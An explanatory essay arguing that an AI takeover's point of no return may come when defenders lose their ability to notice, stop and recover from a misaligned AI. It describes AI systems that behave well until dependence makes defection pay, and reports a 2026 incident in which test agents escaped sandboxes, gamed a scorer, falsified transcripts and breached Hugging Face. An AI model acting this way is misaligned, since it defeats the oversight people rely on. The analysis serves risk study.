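# Loss of the defenders' ability to respond as the point of no return in AI takeover

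## What do decisive advantage and point of no return mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems remove humanity's control over its own future. Most writing on the subject concerns takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Whether such a system would succeed depends on what it can do and on what the defenders can do about it. The defenders are the developers who built the system, governments, the operators of power grids and networks, security teams, and the public. Their response capacity is their ability to notice a misaligned AI, stop it and recover from it without that AI's cooperation. For example, a government that can find out about a misbehaving system only by asking that system for a report has, in this sense, no ability to notice it.

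Most discussions of when an AI takeover might happen focus on how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. A less common claim is that the point of no return may come when the defenders lose their ability to respond. Institutions that hand infrastructure, analysis or security to AI may lose this ability and be unable to recover it, even if the AI becomes no more capable.

Dependence is relying on a system so heavily that removing it would cause serious harm before a substitute was working. A fallback is a way to keep a function running without the system that normally runs it, such as a hospital's diesel generator. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Correlated failure is the failure of many systems at about the same time from a shared cause. For example, the generators at twenty hospitals could all fail if they relied on the same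 fuel depot and it stopped supplying them.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. In other words, an agent has this advantage if an attempt by it to take control of the world would succeed. The agent could be a state, a company or an AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes advantages that one AI holds alone from those that several AIs hold only together.

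Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to dictate the future. He thinks the answer depends on the size of the gap between the leader and its followers. In one of his examples, a project needs twelve months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The first nine months are slow because people still do most of the work of improving the system. The project then reaches a crossover, after which the system does most of that work itself, and the rest takes only three months. If a rival starts six months later on the same schedule, the leader finishes in month twelve and the rival reaches its crossover in month fifteen. Bostrom thinks this six-month lead would be enough for the leader to disable the competition, though it is short by the standard of past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union got its fission bomb about 49 months after the United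 States.

In that example, the gap widens only because the leader advances. But an advantage depends on both parties, so the gap can also widen because the party behind falls further back. The EA Forum's short entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. A few dozen propeller bombers, with fuel and crews, would have met no resistance then, but a modern air force would quickly shoot them down.

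In some everyday cases, only the weaker side changes. A burglar needs five minutes to force a door, and the neighbours, who can hear him, arrive in three. The house is safe from him as long as they live there. If they move away, he can empty the house without any new tools or skills.

The historical evidence is less clear but supports the same conclusion. Commenters on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One cited Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could beat millions. Others replied that the invaders brought diseases to which they were immune and the locals were not, and that large numbers of local rebels joined them. Forum comments are weak evidence, but if the replies are even roughly right, a good part of the Spanish advantage came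 from the condition of the people they attacked.

The relation can also shift in the defenders' favour. In the same thread, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world at the time, because the world was completely unprepared. He added that he would be quite surprised if this were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a very advanced AI might be decisive against rival AI projects that have only today's AI, but not against those slightly behind the leader. So whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on who its opponents are and what state they are in.

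A later version of the EA Forum entry notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to withstand every later attack. An AI that could destroy civilisation but would perish with it does not have a decisive advantage.

Bostrom also distinguishes having a decisive advantage from using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and he thinks it may have had, or been in a position to achieve, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed, in the Baruch plan of 1946, to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. Human organisations have many reasons to hold back, including risk aversion, uncertainty about the outcome, fear of betrayal by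 their own members, and cost. Bostrom argues that these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI much less.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes "plausible political will" in the definition, because Pimpale argues that an option an actor would never use can hardly count as an advantage. This is reasonable for comparing states, whose politics are fairly easy to observe. It works less well for judging when a misaligned AI becomes dangerous, because the AI may have reasons to wait for some time after it becomes able to succeed.

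### The point of no return

People can lose the contest before any AI has a decisive advantage. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) addressed people planning careers in AI safety. They often discuss when takeover will come, because a career plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is a poor one if takeover comes in ten. He thought they should ask instead about the point of no return, which he defined as the day when "AI risk reducers" lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk. It might come years before any AI holds political power.

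In one of his three examples, a superhuman AI agent is still confined so that it cannot act on the world. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AI could oppose those agents, so nobody can now prevent the conquest, though it might take years.

The next example contains no superhuman system at all. Various weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. So much money depends on them that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down, or to keep AIs out of positions of power. In the remaining example AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk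 seriously. (Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the risk reducers themselves fall apart as a community, or get worse at seeking the truth.)

Kokotajlo offers these examples as illustrations and does not estimate how likely they are. They show that "ability to respond" is ambiguous. In the economy and persuasion examples, people could presumably still physically switch the machines off, but they can no longer agree to do it. Kokotajlo clearly means ability in the practical sense, so political paralysis counts as inability.

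He supports the idea with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord was explaining his estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. He counted cases like climate change, where the damage may arrive long after the last chance to avert it, and said that "we should focus on the time of action" rather than the time of the event. In his clearest example, an asteroid strike, the catastrophe happens by his definition on the last day when someone could have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile enough food, which is before the impact.

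The asteroid example also shows, though Ord does not draw this out, that the point of no return depends in part on what means of response the defenders have. He mentions in the same interview that known deflection methods do not work on asteroids big enough to threaten extinction, because an asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across and is about a thousand times harder to push. No launch date would be early enough to deflect an asteroid of that size, so the only deadline left is the one for stockpiling food. If engineers invented a stronger method, there would be a launch deadline again, even though the asteroid would be in the same place.

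Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by the influence of one small group, the people working to reduce AI risk. That is too narrow if the question is whether humanity can still respond. Grid engineers, generals and judges who have never read about AI risk might still shut down a dangerous system once they saw what it was doing. The risk reducers' date could easily fall before humanity's, but it cannot fall after, because if nobody can prevent the loss of control, they cannot either. The broader definition is the time after which people can no longer prevent or undo the loss of control, whether or not the loss is visible. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline over several years, in which case any single date is an approximation.

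Emergency response planners draw a similar line. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher treats these as separate cases. If recovery is extremely costly, responders need a plan for containing the AI, removing the threat and rebuilding. If it is impossible, only measures taken beforehand could have helped. The point of no return is the border between the two cases. Extinction is only one possible outcome beyond it. Gruetzemacher describes permanent outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

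### Four dates

Talk of "when AI takes over" tends to run together:

1. the date when an AI could first succeed if it tried, which is when it gains a decisive strategic advantage;
2. the date when it acts;
3. the date when the harm becomes visible;
4. the date after which people could no longer have prevented or undone the outcome, which is the point of no return.

A hypothetical case, smaller in scale than a world takeover, shows how a decisive advantage and the point of no return can come at different times. A country lets an AI run its power grid, and nobody knows that the AI is misaligned. The AI gains a decisive advantage in 2030, when the last engineers who can run the grid by hand retire. From then on, it could hold the grid against its owners. It acts quietly in 2034 and secures its position within days. Training new engineers takes two years, so the point of no return was 2032, the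 latest people could have started training them to be ready in time. The public notices the harm in 2035, three years too late to start.

The point of no return depends heavily on the time to entrench, which is how long an AI needs, once it acts, to reach a position from which nobody can remove it. The point of no return is the date the AI acts, plus the time to entrench, minus the time the defenders need to get ready. If entrenchment takes a few days, the point of no return is in 2032. If it took three years, the point of no return would be in 2035, and a crew that began training when the public noticed could just about take the grid back.

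The same subtraction gives the last launch date for Ord's asteroid, but an AI, unlike an asteroid, might react to the defenders' preparations. If the system would attack as soon as it noticed new engineers in training, then starting to train them in 2031 would only bring the attack forward, and, unless entrenchment was slow, the last useful moment was before the old engineers retired. When an adversary can watch the defenders prepare, the point of no return moves back towards the date when the adversary could first succeed.

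The dates do not always come in that order, and some may never come. If the United States held a decisive advantage in the late 1940s, it never acted on it, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union built up its bombers and then its missiles. The ability to succeed came and went without a point of no return. In Kokotajlo's example of the boxed agent, people have already lost while the AI still cannot act on the world. Visible harm can appear anywhere in the sequence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports a distinction between decisive loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, and accumulative loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some trigger point. In an accumulative case, people might see a lot of harm for years while they could still turn back.

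## Why might the threshold lie with the defenders and not with the AI?

An AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without improving, if the defenders grew weak enough. Getting from that possibility to a claim about AI takeover takes several steps, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. Whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover depends on the defenders' response capacity as well as on the AI's abilities.
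2. Relying on AI can lower the defenders' response capacity.
3. It can lower it so far that an AI that would once have failed would now succeed, with no better abilities than before.
4. An AI in that position is misaligned and will use the opportunity.
5. The defenders will not rebuild their capacity before it does.
6. No AI will first become capable enough to beat defenders who have kept all their response capacity.

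People draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The weakest is that response capacity matters, which requires only premise 1. A stronger conclusion is that humanity can cross the threshold by losing its ability to respond while AI is still too weak to beat well-prepared defenders. If "the threshold" means the date when an AI gains a decisive advantage, this conclusion requires premises 1, 2 and 3. If it means the point of no return, the conclusion also requires premises 4 and 5, because defenders who are weak for a year and then recover can still prevent a takeover.

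The strongest conclusion is that the defenders' loss of their ability to respond is the only threshold that matters. This conclusion depends on all six premises. Premise 6, a prediction about how capable AI will become, is the hardest to defend. Anyone who expects AI to improve very fast will reject it, since a sufficiently capable AI might win no matter how much of their ability to respond the defenders had kept.

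### An example with invented numbers

A country lets an AI plan its rail and road freight, and nobody knows that the AI is misaligned. The AI begins to entrench itself by copying itself to computers abroad and taking over the accounts that pay the hauliers. It needs 20 days to finish. Staff at the transport ministry need 3 days to notice that something is wrong, ministers need 4 days to decide what to do, and engineers need 2 days to disconnect the AI. The defenders therefore finish on day 9, 11 days before the AI would.

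Now suppose the AI waits five years before acting, without improving at all. In that time the ministry lays off the planners who used to check its routes and relies on the AI's weekly reports, so noticing takes 10 days. Ministers no longer know which towns would run short of food without the AI, so they need 7 days to find out and decide. The engineers who knew where all the connections were have retired, so disconnecting it takes 8 days. The defenders now need 25 days and the AI still needs 20, so the AI wins.

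| Invented case | Notice | Decide | Disconnect | Defenders' total | AI's time to entrench | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little dependence | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 days | 20 days | Defenders win by 11 days |
| Heavy dependence, same AI | 10 | 7 | 8 | 25 days | 20 days | AI wins by 5 days |
| Little dependence, more capable AI | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 days | 5 days | AI wins by 4 days |

The bottom row shows the capability route. The ministry has kept all its people and still needs only 9 days, but a better AI needs only 5 to entrench. In that case, premise 6 is false, and so is the claim that only the defenders' side counts. Because the numbers are invented, they show only that neither route is impossible on its face, not which is more likely.

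The routes can also combine. Suppose the defenders need 9 days and the AI needs 20. The defenders still win if only one thing changes, whether dependence slows them to 14 days or the AI improves until it needs only 12. If both happen, the AI wins by 2 days, and there is no good way to say which side moved the threshold.

The defenders can also lose by being slow at only one step, even if they are quick at the others. If noticing takes 15 days, while deciding still takes 4 and disconnecting 2, the total is 21 days and the AI wins by a day.

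The example adds the three times together because it assumes that each stage waits for the one before, but ministers who had agreed in advance when to disconnect the AI could save most of their 4 days. The example also favours the defenders by assuming that the AI doesn't speed up after it notices an investigation.

It is probably also generous to assume that the AI would still need 20 days. A ministry that depends more on an AI usually gives it more access, and an AI that already runs the signals and pays the hauliers has less left to seize. The time it needs to entrench itself might therefore fall from 20 days to 12 with no change in its abilities. The AI would be in a more powerful position, with more access and more copies at work, but it would score the same as before on any test of what it can do. A developer who watched only those scores would see no sign that anything had changed.

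### Surviving without the AI

Disconnecting the AI in time is not enough. Society must also survive without it until a fallback works.

In the freight example, suppose that shops and depots hold 10 days of food, and that a team of planners with paper timetables needs 6 days to get the trains moving again after ministers disconnect the AI. The country has a difficult week but does not run out of food. Now suppose the planners have all retired and a new team needs 60 days. If ministers disconnect the AI on day 9, the country will run out of food on day 19, which is 50 days before the new team can get the trains moving. The ministers will probably reconnect the AI, so the defenders will lose even though they managed to disconnect it.

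So there are two conditions, and the defenders need both:

- the time to notice, decide and disconnect must be shorter than the AI's time to entrench;
- the time until a fallback works must be shorter than the time society can last without the AI.

The conditions affect each other. Ministers who expect hunger on day 19 will take longer to decide, which is partly why the decision time rose from 4 days to 7. They may never decide if the evidence against the AI is weak and the hunger is certain.

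All of these times are for defenders working without the AI's help. This is easy to forget, because an institution's total capacity can rise while its capacity without the AI falls. Suppose a security team can investigate 100 alarms a day by hand (the numbers are again invented). It buys an AI and investigates 5,000. The managers then cut the staff, and those who remain could investigate only 20 a day by hand. The team's total has risen fiftyfold, but a misaligned AI could skip any alarm. To catch what it skipped, the team would have to work by hand, at a fifth of its original capacity.

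The team could ask a different AI to check the first one. The second AI counts as response capacity as long as it works when the first does not. If both come from the same developer and share a flaw, they may fail together, and the team would be back to handling 20 alarms a day.

### Beatable is not yet irreversible

After its five years of dependence, the transport ministry would lose if the AI started today. But the AI might not start today, and the ministry might spend the next year hiring planners and relearning where the connections are. If the ministry is back to 9 days by the time the AI acts, it can win again.

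The largest gap in the argument is that premises 1 to 3 show at most that a decisive advantage can come from the human side, and such an advantage can be temporary. Defenders reach the point of no return only if something keeps them from rebuilding in time. The AI might act first, perhaps because it sees the rebuilding begin. The defenders' skills might take too long to recover. Or people might be free to rebuild for decades and not do it.

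In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, Paul Christiano gave reasons why handing work to AI may be hard to undo. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who want to stop using it have no comparable alternative. A firm or country that gives it up alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and getting everyone to give it up together is a hard coordination problem. People may also be unsure whether things are going well, and by the time they are sure, the AI systems may have taken control of the mechanisms people would have used to give the work to someone else.

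Christiano also thought that the systems could stop anyone who tried to take back control. He imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems, each about as able as a human. The systems' strength would come from their numbers and from the jobs people had given them, which he thought would by default include running most of the militaries that matter. This is a strong reason to expect that people could not regain control, but it applies only to a world that already has very capable AI. It gives little reason to expect the same for a ministry that relies too heavily on a mediocre planning system and can still afford to hire people.

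### Butler and Wiener

The worry that people might lose the ability to do without their machines is much older than computers. In June 1863, the writer Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that their usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He concluded that people were creating their own successors. People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would probably treat them well.

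Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. He wrote that if anyone replied that this was impossible, the reply itself proved that "the mischief is already done". Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later used the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, since in the same letter he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". But his test for servitude is interesting because it concerns only whether people can still get rid of the machines, and they could lose that ability over fifty years in which the machines did not improve at all. The test also shows that dependence is not enough for a takeover, which is why the argument also needs premise 4. Britain in 1863 could hardly have scrapped its steam engines without great hardship, but the engines had no aims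 of their own and so could not exploit that dependence.

Butler also noticed that the dependence ran both ways. People built, fuelled and repaired the machines, and he thought the machines would be at least as badly off without people as people would be without animals. Likewise, a misaligned AI today cannot safely discard people as long as it needs them to make its chips and repair its power lines, and it may take years to entrench itself.

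Nearly a century later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) took up Butler's warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He rejected the common assumption that humans can always interfere with a machine because they made it. A machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and then criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before braking. His example from computing was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

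Wiener also saw that the ability to act is of little use without information. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position, so a patient strong enough to stand still falls over. Similarly, people with a working off switch may not realize they should use it until it is too late. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

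In most of Wiener's cases the trouble comes from the machine's speed, which is a capability, so they support the capability route at least as well as the other one. But he also describes a loss on the human side, writing that automatic programming takes away from designers and operators an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. His remedy, that people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with what the machines can do, covers both routes. By that standard, people lose control if the machines get ahead or if their own understanding declines.

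### Why a misaligned AI might wait for dependence

In 2019, Christiano described something that neither Butler nor Wiener had, a machine that detects how dependent people have become and changes its behaviour as a result. He expected many AI systems to spread through the economy, the law, government and the armed forces, and he described two ways this could go badly. He thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms everybody, was probably wrong.

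In one scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", training by trial and error makes AI good at goals that are easy to measure, such as raising reported profits or lowering reported crime, and less good at what people actually want, such as worthwhile firms and safe streets. People correct the measures when they stop matching the real aims, but eventually this becomes too hard and they hand it to AI as well. No AI turns on anybody, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People may really be getting richer for much of the time.

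The other way involves what Christiano called influence-seeking systems, which try to keep and expand their own control over money, institutions or weapons. Developers select AI systems that perform well in training, and a system that wanted influence would perform well because that is a good way to get it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Training modifies successful systems a little at a time, which might settle them on the right aims before they are clever enough to scheme, but might not. He later wrote that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he did not think premise 4 more likely than not, although he did the most to develop this version of the argument.

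If such systems exist, they start by giving sound advice and earning money for their owners, since a system that misbehaves early gets shut down. Christiano argued that society then reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, and that the systems now have more to gain from holding influence after a catastrophe than from continuing to behave.

Suppose an AI system has 10 units of influence as long as it follows the rules. If it breaks them, it ends up with 50 units if people fail to recover, and 0 if they recover and remove it. Breaking the rules therefore gives it more influence on average whenever the chance that people fail to recover is above 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, breaking the rules would give it an average of 2.5 units, so it follows them. If people's dependence on AI raises the chance to 30 per cent, the average rises to 15 units, and the system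 breaks the rules even though its aims and abilities have not changed.

The fall in response capacity connects premises 3 and 4, because it makes a takeover possible and also gives the AI its reason to attempt one. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence about what a system will do later if all of those years came before people lost the ability to recover.

Christiano expected the turn to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Response capacity declines unevenly. Suppose the transport ministry's response time has risen from 9 days to 15, which is still safe against an AI that needs 20. Then a flood closes roads and ties up the engineers, and for a month the ministry needs 21 days. The AI would win that month, though it would have lost the month before and might lose the month after. If the ministry's ordinary response time keeps getting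 worse, the ministry will nearly always first become unable to win during a bad month like this one, well before its ordinary response time reaches 20 days.

A crisis also causes failures by itself. It puts automated systems into situations unlike those they were trained on, so some of them break down, which moves conditions even further from what the others were trained on. People panic, and the ordinary rewards for doing one's job stop working. In Christiano's account, much of the damage comes from plain malfunction. Unlike an ordinary disaster, though, it leaves behind influence-seeking systems that people cannot get rid of.

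Critics replied that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so have a reason to police one another. One critic pointed out that no country would easily recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody worries about this because the leaders have no way to coordinate it. This is a good objection to a planned uprising, but it has less force against a cascade. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power at about the same time without an overall agreement. In the invented example, once a few systems have broken the rules, people are less likely to recover if another does, so a system that would never have acted first may benefit from joining after others have.

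Christiano also did not say whether AI would have to control armies before a failure became irrecoverable, or whether control over power and water would be enough. He did not specify how well the systems would have to cooperate to keep people from shutting them down one at a time. Without some answer to these questions, nobody could tell whether a particular country had passed the point he describes. He did hold that failure would come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for people to lose than in an outright war. If he is right, a test of whether AI could defeat a united humanity would date the point of no return too late.

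### Losing control when no AI plans it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever schemes. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

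People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work, pays most of the tax (through the profits it earns) and provides the government's security, the government has much less reason to care what its citizens think. Something similar already happens in states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to people whose taxes they do not need.

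This can happen without anyone plotting it. A firm replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a state automates its army because its rivals have. Each AI may do exactly what its owner asked. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, if people lose their wages and the state supports them with taxes on AI, they avoid poverty but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

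In this account, there is no particular day on which an AI acts, so we can't measure how long it takes to entrench itself and compare that with the defenders' 9 or 25 days. There may still be a point of no return, because people who have lost their economic and political influence no longer have the means to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process could leave humanity unable to recover, though they think people can still intervene now.

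Their account also only partly supports the idea that the threshold can come from the human side while AI does not improve. It requires no sudden jump in ability, but it does assume that AI comes to compete with people at almost every kind of work, even if slowly. One mechanism they describe, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, does not require such capable AI. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it. The skills then decline before any AI can do the job, even if no AI ever can.

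Anticipatory disinvestment reinforces itself, since a shortage of trained people is a further reason to turn to AI. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a more general pattern, a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to it, leaving them less able to prevent the next loss. When organised crime takes over a city, it frightens witnesses and bribes officers. This makes the next crime harder to prosecute and leaves the gang with more money and a more fearsome reputation to use against the next witness. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would have fought it.

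Losses of response capacity could spiral until they are irreversible, because rebuilding requires some of the capacity that has been lost. In an invented example, a country starts with 100 units of response capacity, the most it can have. Dependence wears away 10 units a year, and each year the country can rebuild 15 per cent of what it has. At 100 units it can rebuild 15, which is more than it loses, so it stays at 100. If a shock reduces it to 80 units, it rebuilds 12 a year and slowly recovers. If the shock reduces it to 60, it rebuilds only 9. It has 59 units the next year and just under 58 the year after, and the losses grow each year. The threshold is about 67 units, so this country passes the point of no return while it still has two thirds of its capacity and most people would say it was coping.

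*Disempowerment spirals* also argues, without using numbers, that the critical threshold typically comes well before the victim is helpless, at least if no help comes from outside. A city controlled by a gang can ask the national police for help, and a patient with HIV can take drugs that other people invented, but humanity as a whole has no one outside it to turn to.

These examples are limited evidence, because a list of spirals that ended badly leaves out the many that did not. People do recover from burnout, and cities do sometimes get rid of their gangs. In the invented country, the outcome depends on the 15 per cent figure. At 25 per cent, the dividing line drops to 40 units and the same shock does no lasting harm. Nobody has measured the corresponding figure for a society that relies on AI.

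The essay acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks follow this pattern. The strongest objection, according to the essay, is that humanity may never have been empowered enough in the first place, because it could not see the big dangers coming or could not coordinate to control them. The essay treats this as a stretch, since people would probably still have had the problem under control at some early stage. But if the objection is correct, humanity would have little ability to respond that dependence on AI could destroy, and the date of a takeover would depend almost entirely on when an AI became able to attempt one.

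## What must defenders be able to do in order to respond?

The transport ministry in the freight example had to notice the AI, decide what to do, disconnect it, and keep the country fed until a fallback worked. Real defenders also have to identify which system they are dealing with and afterwards repair what it damaged, which makes six steps in total.

| Step | Who does it now | What it requires | What happens if it fails |
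|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developers' monitoring teams; security staff wherever the AI turns up | Records the AI cannot alter, and people who read them | Nobody begins the other steps |
| Attribute | Security teams, forensic firms, intelligence agencies | Evidence from both ends of the attack | Victims can protect only themselves, and a government may blame the wrong party |
| Decide | On-call staff and executives; ministers in a national emergency | Someone with authority, and a rule for acting while in doubt | The AI keeps running although people know about it |
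| Stop the system | The developer, if the AI is on its machines; otherwise the owner of each machine | A list of where the AI runs, and controls it does not hold | The AI can undo any repair |
| Keep essential services going | Operators of power, water, food, finance and hospitals | Fallbacks that work without the AI | People switch the AI back on |
| Repair | Owners of the damaged systems | Clean backups, and knowledge of what the AI changed | The same AI or another gets back in |

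These steps need not happen in order. A company can throw out an intruder before it knows who is behind the intrusion, and a sensible operator arranges fallbacks years before needing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the capacity to interrupt an AI separately from the capacity to recover afterwards, but points out that the same institutions may supply both. The engineers who know how to disconnect a system are often the ones who would rebuild it, so a company that lets them go weakens its ability to do both.

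### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in a test called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the internet.

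Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They escaped their sandboxes through flaws in a shared store of software packages, where they also left one another messages. They then entered Hugging Face using access credentials they had found exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems.

At OpenAI's offices, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

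| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package store, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
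| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI it was |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI; staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has suggested that they were attempting a takeover. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Defenders would probably need longer against an AI that was determined to avoid them or keep what it had taken, but these dates cannot show how much longer.

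In another respect, the case makes OpenAI's defences look weaker than they usually are, because its products have safeguards that the tested models lacked. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that one of these safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

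### Noticing, and telling the people affected

During the attack on Hugging Face, several layers of security software produced warnings, but nobody connected them or treated them as urgent enough at the time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). By OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with eventually connecting the warnings. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

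An organisation can hold the right information for weeks without the people who could act on it knowing. A team at OpenAI observed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

That problem is worse between organisations. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. Unless Australian officials had found the access themselves, they could not begin any of the other five steps until OpenAI told them.

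The dates show that the speed of a government's response can depend on a foreign company's monitoring and its willingness to report, though they do not show that the access did any damage.

Both companies reconstructed events largely from logs, which a misaligned AI has reason to falsify. The ExploitGym agents tried to falsify theirs because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale.

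On 19 July, other agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to hide its actions from its overseers could have used those credentials to try to interfere with the monitoring.

### Finding out whose AI it is

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already expelled the intruder but did not know which model had driven the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

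OpenAI and Hugging Face found the answer by combining their investigations. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI's responders were tracing what looked like a separate internal problem when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own incident. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its records.

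Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was responsible for the agents, but it could secure only its own systems. Nobody could stop the agents at their source without knowing where they were running. OpenAI continued the tests until 19 July, when agents broke further into its own infrastructure.

Defenders may also need to know what an AI wants, since that is their best guide to what it will do next. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face still differ on this. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*), and OpenAI likewise wrote that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. These explanations are similar, and all the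 investigators had extraordinary access. METR has called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to the training that caused it, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

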